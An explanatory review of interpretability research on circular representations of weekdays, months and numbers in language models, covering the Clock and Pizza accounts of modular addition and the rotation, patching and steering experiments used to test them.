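# Rotation and phase-shift interventions on periodic representations of dates and numbers

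## What is a periodic representation, and what does rotating one mean?

A language model represents words and numbers internally as long lists of values. For things that repeat in a cycle, such as weekdays, months or the last digit of a number, part of that list often behaves like a position on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday and December next to January. This is called a periodic representation. A rotation or phase-shift intervention changes the position on the circle without changing the prompt. For example, researchers move the representation of "Monday" to where "Thursday" would be and check whether the model's answer also shifts by three days.

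### The parts of a model that matter here

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Every token starts out as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and that vector passes through a stack of layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the rule for one layer as

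h(new) = h(old) + a + m

where a is the output of the layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time. Since a layer only ever adds to the vector, each token has one running total, and the name for that total is the residual stream. An activation is any internal value of this sort that the model computes on a given prompt. After the last layer the model turns the final token's vector into one raw score for each possible next token. These scores are the logits, and the token with the highest logit is the model's preferred answer.

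The vectors have thousands of entries, too many to inspect directly. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most and ranks them. Researchers often first notice a circle by plotting the vectors along the top few directions. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, fitted to predict a label. For example, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fits probes that recover a number's remainder on division by 10 from the vector for that number. A circular probe predicts a point on a circle instead of a label. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but establishing whether the model uses it requires editing the vector.

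### Points on a circle

A circle of period T puts the value n at the point

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

and the angle 2πn/T is the phase of n. Turning any point (x, y) by an angle φ gives (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ). Put in the point for n, let φ be 2πk/T, and the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum give (cos 2π(n+k)/T, sin 2π(n+k)/T), which is the point for n + k. So adding k and turning by 2πk/T are the same operation, whatever n was.

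After T steps the point is back where it started, so its position on the circle gives only the remainder after division by T. A circle with T = 10 represents the units digit but cannot distinguish 3 from 13, so numbers need several circles. Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. A Fourier feature is the pair of directions in activation space that carries the cosine and sine for one period.

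Weekdays are the simplest example. If Monday is 0, its point is at (1, 0). The correct answer to the prompt "Two days from Monday is" is Wednesday. Rotating Monday's point by 3 × 360/7 = 154.3 degrees moves it to (−0.901, 0.434), which is Thursday's position. The edit leaves the "two" unchanged, so the predicted answer is Saturday, two days after Thursday. This prediction is fairly demanding because damage to the activation could produce any of the other days, and only Saturday counts as a success.

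Editing the input circle tests where the model gets the day from, so a success would not show how the model adds. Saturday is the predicted answer whether the model adds two by turning the circle further or reads "Thursday" off the circle and then adds two by some other means.

### Three edits that go by one name

People use "rotation" loosely for three different operations. A literal rotation turns the activation by an angle around the centre, starting from its actual position. This preserves its distance from the centre and any error in its position.

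The second sets the point to the target's ideal position, wherever it was before. Engels, Michaud and colleagues did this for weekdays and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They fit a circular probe to the top five principal components of the activations, then used the probe in reverse to write the target day's point. They also replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average over all prompts (mean ablation), so that no other copy of "Monday" in the vector could interfere. The edit needs only the label "Thursday", not an activation from a "Thursday" prompt.

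The third edit replaces the activation with the value of a fitted formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit one formula, a straight line plus several circles (the "helix"), to the activations for the numbers 0 to 99, then patch in the formula's value for the number they want.

Turning and setting give the same result when the starting point lies on its ideal spot. If it sits 20 degrees past Monday, turning leaves it 20 degrees past Thursday, while setting removes the error. This difference may hardly matter in tidy prompts of a single form, but it does in ordinary text. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) used excerpts from a large web corpus, each ending in a weekday, and found that activations for the same weekday scatter with a typical radius of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring weekdays are only 0.90 times the ring's radius apart. Some of that scatter could come from the preceding text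 shifting all seven weekdays equally. The ring's centre would then shift too, and turning about the old centre would put the activation in the wrong place.

Setting a point and patching in a curve give the same result only if the curve is a single circle, both edits fill the rest of the vector with the same average, and the probe and the curve use the same directions for the circle. With several circles, "add 3" means turning the period-2 circle by 180 degrees, the period-5 circle by 216 and the period-10 circle by 108, and moving the straight-line part along by three. Starting from 5 and turning only the period-10 circle gives a vector with a units digit of 8 on that circle but odd parity on the period-2 circle, and no odd whole number ends in 8.

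### Measuring what an edit did

Logit difference is the most common measure but also the least standardized. Engels and colleagues subtract the target answer's logit from the original answer's logit after the edit, so a successful edit gives a negative figure. Kantamneni and Tegmark report how much the patch raises a single answer's logit compared with the unpatched run, so their successes are positive. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable. Both versions are good at detecting partial effects. For example, if Wednesday's logit leads Saturday's by 6 before an edit and by 1 after it, the edit has had an effect even though the model still answers Wednesday.

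The share of answers that exactly match the prediction, which some studies call interchange intervention accuracy, would count that case as a failure. This measure is stricter and comes closer to testing whether behaviour changes as the arithmetic predicts. However, it treats a near miss the same as no effect, and it means little on questions the model gets wrong without any edit. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoid the second problem in their own patching by using only prompts the model answers correctly.

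The effect can also be measured as a fraction of what patching the whole activation achieves. A logit shift of 3 is impressive if replacing the entire vector gives 3.5, but much less so if it gives 10. The whole-vector patch is only an approximate ceiling, since a partial patch can exceed it. When the task was to find a number's remainder after division by 2, Kantamneni and Tegmark got a best effect of 1.11 from their fitted curve and 0.98 from the full activation. The fraction also becomes unstable at layers where the full patch has little effect.

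All three measures can test either sufficiency or necessity, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) insist on keeping separate in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A sufficiency test puts the right activation into a run on a different prompt and checks whether this restores the right answer. A necessity test corrupts the activation in a run that was producing the right answer and checks whether the model now gets it wrong. Neither result implies the other. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, although the model uses both. If the answer needs both together, restoring only one has no effect. Large models also have backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, in one case making up about 0.7 of the lost effect, so a weak necessity result is hard to interpret. For circles, the sufficiency test keeps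 the circle and averages out everything else at that token, while the necessity test removes the circle and keeps everything else.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output as intended even if the model never uses that direction for the purpose, so even a clean sufficiency result can mislead. The direction can be a blend of two others, one that differs between the prompts but affects nothing downstream, and one that could change the output but normally stays the same across prompts. Patching along the blend uses the difference in the first to change the second. Makelov et al. argue that this is less likely with edits to the residual stream, where most circle experiments take place, than with edits inside an MLP.

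### Small transformers, the Clock and the Pizza

Researchers first found the circles in much smaller networks that did only modular addition, addition that wraps round at a fixed number as hours do at 12. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 53. While the network had memorised its training examples but still failed on new ones, the principal components of its number vectors showed no structure. By the time it answered new examples perfectly, the vectors lay on a circle.

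Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer did with such circles when adding modulo 113. The network places a and b on circles at five frequencies. For each frequency w, a multiple of 2π/113, it multiplies and combines the coordinates:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and likewise for the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets a logit built from cos w(a+b−c), which is largest when c is the correct sum. Waves of this form explain 95% of the variance in the logits. Both kinds of test come out about as cleanly as anyone could ask. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the MLP that carry these cosines and sines, the network's error (its loss) halved, from an already tiny figure. When they removed those ten and kept all the others, the loss rose to 5.27, worse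 than the 4.73 that blind guessing among 113 answers would give.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and found that it has a rival. The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, and attention can do that. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention at a constant, so that the network could no longer multiply in this way, and trained it to add modulo 59. It learned the task anyway. Its number vectors still formed circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of a and b is

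cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so it points along half the angle of the sum, possibly backwards. The network doubles the angle with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily, using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This is the Pizza, after the slices into which the midpoints fall. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a matching regularity in single neurons, each of which holds one frequency and has an output phase exactly twice its input phase.

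The two methods produce different logits. The Clock gives cos w(a+b−c). The Pizza gives the same wave multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so the size of its logits depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. It fails when the inputs are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. Using several circles at once mostly fixes this. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. When single circles were isolated in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular number vectors.

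Researchers now disagree about whether the Clock exists outside theory. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published and found the Pizza's disc of midpoints in its first layer. After training hundreds of networks, they concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally and that both designs run the same algorithm. An overlapping team, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe that algorithm as an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining information from several cycles.

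In the networks from *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which add modulo 31, the correct logit barely depends on the distance between the inputs. Every network scores at least 0.976 on a scale devised by Zhong and colleagues, whose Pizza network scored 0.17 and Clock network 0.85. These scores seem to rule out the plain Pizza formula, but they don't establish that the networks use the Clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that take in the two numbers side by side, and those show no dependence on distance either, even though they don't add angles in the first layer.

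Experts disagree about the method used by two well-studied toy networks that both contain a circle, and a circle in a general language model is even weaker evidence of the model's method. That circle may not exist for arithmetic at all, since Fu and colleagues found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in counts of how often each number occurs in text. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add with the Clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) then traced how the same Llama model works out six months after August, and found that it computes 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and only afterwards converts 14 into February.

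## Does moving a day or month to another point on its circle change the answer?

To add six months to August, a model must first get "August" from its activations, whether it then adds in base ten or by turning a circle. Engels and colleagues tested whether the starting month or day of the week comes from the circle. They moved the starting month or day to another point on the circle and measured whether the model's preference between answers shifted too. On average it did, for both days and months in both models they edited, as long as they made the edit in the earlier layers. They did not report how often the predicted answer became the model's top answer, so the edit could have failed in many individual cases despite a strong average effect.

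The experiment was part of an argument about how models represent concepts. Many researchers assumed that each concept has a single direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. A circle takes two directions, and either one alone is ambiguous. With Monday at angle 0, for instance, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) first published the work as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* and concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in calendar questions, which is a stronger claim than the edits can support.

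### The calendar questions

The weekday prompt is "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the month prompt is "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Engels and colleagues combined each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days, for 49 prompts, and each of the twelve months with durations of one to twelve months, for 144. They took the day or month with the highest logit as the answer and ignored all other tokens.

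| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |

GPT-2 can't do either task, as it does about as well as random guessing, which would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right. It still has circles for weekdays and months, so finding a circle in a model is not enough to infer that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues edited only Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Neither model can do modular arithmetic in general, since both do no better than guessing when the prompt is a bare "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

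The scores also vary with the wording and the model version. On questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?", *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama 3.1 8B scores 92% on weekdays and 82% on months, which reverses the order in the table.

### Writing a new day onto the circle

The edit changes one token, the starting day or month, at one layer at a time. Suppose the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the target is Thursday.

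Engels and colleagues first collect the residual stream vector at the day's token from all 49 prompts. In Mistral each vector has 4,096 entries. With so many entries and so few prompts, a probe could place every day perfectly on a circle even if the vectors had no circular structure at all. To avoid this, they reduce each vector to its top five principal components. If W is the 5 × 4,096 matrix that does so, the circular probe is the 2 × 5 matrix P that minimises

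sum over prompts of ‖P W x − circle(d)‖²

where x is the vector, d is the number of the day and circle(d) is that day's point on a circle of period 7 (12 for months).

Then they write the target's point back into the model. The new vector is

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(target) − P W x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the day token's vector over all prompts. The term P W x̄ is the point at which the probe places this average vector, so the bracket holds the move needed to get from there to Thursday. P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P. Many different changes to the five components would produce the same move on the circle, and the pseudoinverse picks the smallest. Wᵀ then converts the five components back into 4,096 entries. Applying the probe to x* returns exactly circle(target), because W Wᵀ and P P⁺ are both identity matrices (assuming that the probe's two rows are independent).

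Engels and colleagues print the formula with x̄ in place of P W x̄ inside the bracket. They can't have computed this, since it subtracts a list of 4,096 numbers from a list of two. The misprint probably matters little for the results. Seven evenly spaced points average to the centre of the circle, so a probe that fits well places x̄ close to (0, 0) and the correction is small.

Engels and colleagues make a second slip in describing the runs. They write that the "clean" runs, which supply the target, use the 6 or 11 other possible values of β, their symbol for the duration. But the edit changes the starting day, so a clean run with the same starting day and a different duration would just replace Monday's point with Monday's point. They must mean the other starting days or months. There are as many durations as starting points, so the totals are the same either way, with 49 × 6 = 294 weekday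 edits and 144 × 11 = 1,584 month edits.

The formula for x* doesn't include the original vector x, so the edit also erases any information the token carried about the duration. The day's vector can carry this information because the duration comes before the day in these prompts. Engels and colleagues note that much of the linear structure in their plots of this token comes from the duration. After the edit, the model has to get the duration, "two", from elsewhere in the prompt.

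Every edit towards Thursday therefore writes the same vector, whether the prompt began with Monday or Sunday. If the duration is also the same, the two edited runs are nearly identical, and differ only if information about the original day had already reached a later token before the edit. So in the early layers, the 294 weekday edits produce about 49 distinct outcomes, each compared with six different original answers.

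### How large the effect was

The measure is the logit difference, in the example Wednesday's logit minus Saturday's, averaged over all the edits, so success gives a negative figure. (The printed symbols are those of the starting days, but the comparison only makes sense between answers.) Engels and colleagues compared the circle edit with three others at the same token:

- replacing the whole vector with the one from a real run on the target prompt
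- replacing only the five principal components with those from that run, and leaving everything else alone
- replacing the vector with the average, so that it contains no particular day

The design determines what some of these interventions should give in the early layers. Suppose the unedited model favours the right answer over the other days' answers by m logits on average. Replacing the whole vector effectively turns the Monday prompt into a Thursday prompt, so the gap becomes −m. Using the average vector removes all information about the day, so changing Monday to Thursday and changing Thursday to Monday produce the same logits. Their gaps are therefore equal and opposite, and the average over all pairs is 0.

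An edit that only damaged the stored day could therefore lower the figure from m only to about 0. To lower it well below 0, the edit has to add usable information about the new day.

Engels and colleagues found that editing only the circle has almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole vector in the early layers of both models, on both tasks. The match is closest for weekdays. The weekday plots span about 2.5 logits either side of zero for Mistral and 2 for Llama, while the month plots span about 5 either side for both. The effect fades at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token, and later edits to the day's own token come too late to change the answer.

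Changing two numbers in a plane therefore has nearly the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole 4,096-entry vector, at least for these prompts. A random plane or a badly placed circle would not produce this result.

It is unclear why months match less well. One possible reason is that they are closer together. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and neighbouring weekdays 0.87, so an error of the same size is more likely to give the wrong month than the wrong weekday. The models may also store information about months that a single circle leaves out.

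The circle edit usually beat the five-component patch as well, even though the patch transfers the new day's position on the circle plus three further dimensions. This is probably because the circle edit averages out the rest of the vector, while the patch leaves it as it was on a prompt about Monday. If the remaining directions still carry "Monday" in a form the model uses, they will pull the answer back towards Wednesday. Part of the gap could instead come from the new position, because the circle edit writes an ideal point and the patch copies whatever the other run contained. Still, the comparison suggests that these models also store the day outside the circle.

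### A plane from a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues found the circle by using weekday labels to search for one in weekday questions. For the version they presented at ICLR 2025, they repeated the Mistral weekday edit with a plane from a more general search.

The search used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. For an activation x it computes

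D · ReLU(E x)

E gives each dictionary entry a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and D adds up the entries' directions, weighted by the remaining scores. Training pushes the result to be close to x and penalises using many entries at once. Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 entries each for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral's 32 layers, on over a billion tokens of data including web text and instruction data.

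Two directions can span a circle's plane, but the autoencoder then needs both for almost every point. The sparsity penalty is lower if it learns many directions spread around the circle, because each point then needs fewer. Engels and colleagues saw this when they trained small autoencoders on artificial circles, so a circle in a real dictionary should appear as a family of similar directions.

To find such families at layer 8, they linked each entry to the two most similar entries, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each of the resulting 2,700 or so connected groups as a candidate. They inspected roughly 2,000 by eye and found circles for weekdays and for months, but no other clear case of a feature that needs more than one dimension.

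Engels and colleagues make the edit in the plane of the second and third principal components of the weekday group's reconstruction. They leave out the first component because it usually tracks how strongly the feature is present, not which day it is. They then use the weekday labels to fit a circular probe in that plane, so the general search determines the plane but not each day's position on it.

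They tried the edit at layers 6 to 10. The table gives the average logit differences they report for layers 8 and 6; lower differences are better.

| Source of the plane (both from layer 8) | Edit at layer 8 | Edit at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the task's five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Probe in the sparse autoencoder's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the autoencoder's plane does worse than the other probe by a bit over a fifth. Engels and colleagues call this a slight decrease, which seems fair because the plane came from general text and that probe came from the test questions.

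The layer 6 figures are more surprising. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers should have similar representations, and a plane that really carries the weekday should also work two layers earlier. The autoencoder's plane does, with a slightly larger effect than at layer 8. The probe from the task's principal components gives 0.029, which is about what erasing the day would give. Its directions evidently worked at layer 8 but were of no use to the model at layer 6.

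Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be finding "more 'true' (or at least more robust) features". "Robust" seems the safer word, since the evidence is one circle in one model. The evidence is still useful because the circle edit does not depend on a probe tailored to 49 prompts. It has most of the same effect when it uses a plane from a broad search over ordinary text, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to the tailoring.

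### How often did the answer change?

On their conference poster, Engels and colleagues write that moving the hidden state along the circle "predictably changes the model's output". On average, the logits do move in the predicted direction. A reader might also take the sentence to mean that the model's top answer changes to the predicted day or month, for example to Saturday when Monday becomes Thursday, but neither the main text nor the appendices report how often that happens.

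The average logit difference doesn't show which answer the model gives. For example, if Saturday has a logit of 10, Wednesday 7 and Friday 11 after an edit, the logit difference (Wednesday minus Saturday) is −3. This is better than the averages in the table, but the model answers Friday.

This is a realistic worry for Mistral, which often answers one step too early even without an edit. In the appendix's prompt-by-prompt list of mistakes, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers are exactly one day early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers are one month early. It gets all seven of the "seven days from" questions wrong.

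The error bars also give little information about single edits. They show how precisely Engels and colleagues know the average. They cover 96% and come from the standard formula, which divides the spread of the individual values by the square root of their number. If the 294 weekday values at layer 8 had a standard deviation of 3 logits (a made-up figure), the bar around −2.58 would extend only 0.36 either way. But if the values also followed a bell curve, about 19% of the edits would still leave the original answer ahead of the target. The bars are probably too narrow, because the formula treats all 294 values as independent when the early layers produce only about 49 distinct outcomes.

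A low hit rate wouldn't necessarily count against the circle, either. After a perfect edit from Monday to Thursday, the model would behave exactly as it does when the prompt starts from Thursday, including making its usual mistakes. Llama 3 8B answers "Tuesday" for every duration from one to six days after Thursday, which is correct only for five days. So if a perfect edit turned "two days from Monday" into "two days from Thursday", Llama should answer Tuesday, although the correct answer is Saturday.

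The edits cover each combination of target and duration equally often, so a perfect edit would have a hit rate equal to the model's unedited score. That is 59% for Llama and 63% for Mistral on weekdays, and 99% and 87% on months.

The averages include all these cases. According to the lists of mistakes, Llama answers both the original and the target question correctly in only 100 of its 294 weekday edits, and Mistral in 152. Both do much better on months, with 1,562 of 1,584 for Llama and 1,242 for Mistral. The circle edit comes closest to whole-vector patching on weekdays, which is a little awkward because the models' own answers are least reliable there. The natural test would be to count how often the edited model names the predicted month on Llama's month questions, which Llama almost always answers correctly before the edit.

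Engels and colleagues recorded the model's top answer in one experiment, a sweep over positions in the plane at Mistral's layer 5. That experiment was designed to test how points off the circle affect the model's answer, so it doesn't give a success rate for the 294 edits.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* measured a hit rate of this kind by swapping the starting day or month between pairs of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave exactly the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. For example, putting October from one prompt into "two months after April" should produce December. But the swaps were made at the final token, in an eight-dimensional subspace that the researchers had trained specifically to make the swaps succeed. Engels and colleagues fitted their two-dimensional probe only to read the day, and never adjusted it to improve the effect on the answer. The 95% therefore shows that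 a small part of Llama's activations can control which month the model starts from, but it can't be used to estimate how often interventions on the circle would succeed.

### What mean ablation leaves open

Because the edit averages out the rest of the vector, it tests only whether the circle is sufficient to steer the model's preference. The model might still track the day without the circle, and the weaker effect of the five-component patch is some evidence that it would.

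Calling the circle "the fundamental unit of computation" requires more evidence than showing that a change to it is sufficient to change the answer. If a model keeps one copy of the day on a circle and another elsewhere, and can work from either, then writing to the circle alone will succeed in this experiment even though the circle is only one of the usable inputs.

Later studies have edited the same kinds of prompt without any averaging. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) used the month prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which answer 95%, 85% and 70% of the questions correctly. To turn January into February, they take the average vector at the month's token over all the February prompts, subtract the average over the January prompts, and add the difference to the activation. This leaves any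 other information at that token in place. They measure how much the gap between the two answers' logits shifts in favour of the new answer, so a positive figure means success.

In all three models, the edit had its main effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Editing the word for the duration in the same way also worked, and weekdays and clock times showed the same pattern. These results extend the early-layer result to another family of models and show that it doesn't depend on averaging out the rest of the vector. They are weaker evidence about the circle itself, because the difference between two monthly averages includes every direction in which the months differ, and the circle accounts for only two of them. Haim and McNamee also report average shifts in preference, so their results don't give the hit rate either.

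*Spokes, not a Ring* uses nearly the same edit for weekdays. If a is the activation and c(Monday) and c(Thursday) are the average vectors for the two days, the new activation is

a + c(Thursday) − c(Monday)

Any difference between this particular "Monday" and the average Monday carries over to the new "Thursday". The intervention again moves the whole average, not just its position in one plane.

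So one kind of edit changes only the circle and averages out the rest, while the other keeps the rest but changes more than the circle. Changing the circle alone and leaving everything else intact would be more informative. If the answer still followed the circle with every other trace of "Monday" present, that would be much stronger evidence that the model relies on the circle. Engels and colleagues come closest to this with the five-component patch, which usually worked less well than their own edit.

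Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer. They took the final token's activations at layer 25 of Mistral on the weekday prompts and subtracted what a regression could predict from the starting day and the duration separately. The remainder formed a clear circle, with the prompts arranged by the correct answer. They took this as a hint that the model might be using something like the Clock or the Pizza in its late layers. However, their edits all act on the starting day or month, and in the first version of the paper they said they had not found a small set of neurons that carries out the Clock.

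*Arithmetic in the Wild* looked for the same circles in Llama 3.1 8B, again with probes on the top five principal components. The probes found a circle for the starting day or month at its own token throughout the layers. At the final token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two inputs by layer 18. This delay is consistent with the model adding in base ten and then converting the sum to a day or month.

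## Does the model read a continuous angle or only recognise the listed days?

The calendar edits described so far all moved the activation to the position of a real day or month. They would succeed even if the model treated these positions as separate labels that happen to lie in a ring, and the space between, for example, Thursday and Friday had no meaning.

A rotation account, in which the model reads an angle, also predicts that the angle will determine the answer at positions between days. The formulas behind the Clock hold for three tenths of a day as well as for whole days, so a model that adds angles should give sensible answers for fractions of a day.

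### Sweeping the disc in Mistral

Engels and colleagues used the same circle edit as before at layer 5 of Mistral 7B, but swept the point over radii from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and over 100 evenly spaced angles. The real days belong at radius 1, 51.4 degrees apart, so there are about 14 angles per day. For each position, they recorded the day with the highest logit, and they repeated the sweep for several durations.

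If only the angle matters, the map of answers should divide into seven wedges running from the centre out to radius 2. Changing "two days" to "three days" should rotate the wedges back by one, since the position that gave Wednesday would now give Thursday. At the exact centre, every angle gives the same point and the edited vector contains no information about the day, so Mistral can give only one default answer for each duration. That answer probably also covers a small area around the centre, where the signal from the day is weak.

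Engels and colleagues concluded from their maps that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle. They present the maps as pictures and don't count how many positions follow the wedge rule. The wedges needn't be equal, because Mistral often gets weekday questions wrong and can give the same answer in two neighbouring wedges.

Even perfect wedges would not show that the angle is a continuous variable. Suppose a model scores each day by cos(θ − θₖ), where θ is the stored angle and θₖ is the angle of day k. The day with the largest cosine wins. Now suppose another model just remembers seven points and picks the nearest. The squared distance from a point at radius r and angle θ to day k is

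r² + 1 − 2r cos(θ − θₖ)

Since r² + 1 is the same for all seven days, the nearest day is also the one with the largest cosine, so the two models produce identical maps except at the centre. Recording only the top day also hides whether the logits change gradually or suddenly at a boundary.

### Is anything stored between Monday and Tuesday?

In the circles that Engels and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders, the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. To find text that would fill the gaps, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations into the plane of the top two principal components for the plain day names. The "very early" phrases lay nearer to the previous day and the "very late" ones nearer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

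These observations involved no edits, so they don't show that Mistral uses the shift. They also come from layer 30 of 32, long after the layers where moving the starting day stopped affecting calendar answers.

*Spokes, not a Ring* repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", using 22 clock times. The activations shifted in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle changed evenly through the day, times from early morning to late evening would have covered most of that gap. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far.

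The researchers then filled this gap by moving the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the angle encodes time, moving halfway should shift the predicted time by twelve hours. Llama's prediction moved by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. The researchers also took the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that runs along the ring, and moved the activation the same distance in the remaining direction. This shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So Llama does represent the time of day at the weekday's token, but apparently not in the angle.

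A position between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. To test this, *Spokes, not a Ring* used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre instead of round the ring. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence specified one day, and about as well aligned with a single day as before. The result is clearest for days two or three apart. It is less clear for adjacent days, the case in question here, because their clusters are too close to separate cleanly.

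Activations from ordinary web text don't seem to fill the gaps between days either. Most of the wide scatter of same-day activations mentioned earlier comes from context that shifts all seven days together. When the researchers replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

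### From Monday to Friday along a curve

Work from the interpretability company Goodfire gives more support to a continuous reading. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They edited the final token's activation at layer 28 of 32, where it encodes the answer and not just the starting day.

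To fit the curve, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged those that share a correct answer to get one point for each day. They then joined the seven points with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes through every point. To steer from one day to another, they took 50 points along the curve, substituted each into the model's activations on 16 prompts, and averaged the output probabilities.

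Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* gives the example of moving an activation from Monday to Friday. As the activation moves around the ring of days, the probability shifts from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. A straight path between the same endpoints cuts across the inside of the ring, where the model often predicts tokens that are not days. Wurgaft and colleagues call sudden jumps between non-adjacent days "teleportation".

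They measured how unnatural each path was by comparing the model's output at every position with a second curve, fitted through its ordinary average output probabilities for the seven days. If p is the edited output and q is the nearest point on that curve, the distance is −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two match. They call the total distance along the path its energy, and lower energy means more natural outputs. The curved path had far lower energy than the straight one for both weekdays and months.

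The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the edits along the curve replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while the edits along the straight line replaced the whole vector, according to the appendix. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) limited both paths to the 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, and the advantage disappeared. The table gives the energies from both papers, but only comparisons within a row are meaningful because the models and prompts differ.

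| What the edits replace | Weekdays, curve | Weekdays, line | Months, curve | Months, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve: 64 components; line: whole vector | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Both: 64 components | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.112 |

The weekday tie is weak evidence against the curve, because neither path steered the model well. The target day was the top token at the end of the path for only 29% of pairs, and any day was the top token at only about 5% of positions. When Oozeer and colleagues replaced the whole vector along a path they had learned by another method, the target was the top token for 76% of pairs. The month result is stronger evidence, because both paths ended with the target month on top for every pair and the straight line still had slightly lower energy. However, 82% of the in-between months became the top prediction somewhere along the curve, compared with 37%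 of the in-between weekdays.

The orderly sequence of days is also weaker evidence for a continuous variable than it looks, because the spline is built to pass through the average activation for each day. A model that recognised only the seven days would produce the same sequence. Joining the seven averages with straight segments would be a useful control.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a sequence of outputs along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.75 against 0.32 for months. This shows that the bend in the path matters for the output. But the chosen outputs pass through every day, so the search would be drawn towards the activations for those days whether the model reads a continuous angle or only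 recognises the listed days.

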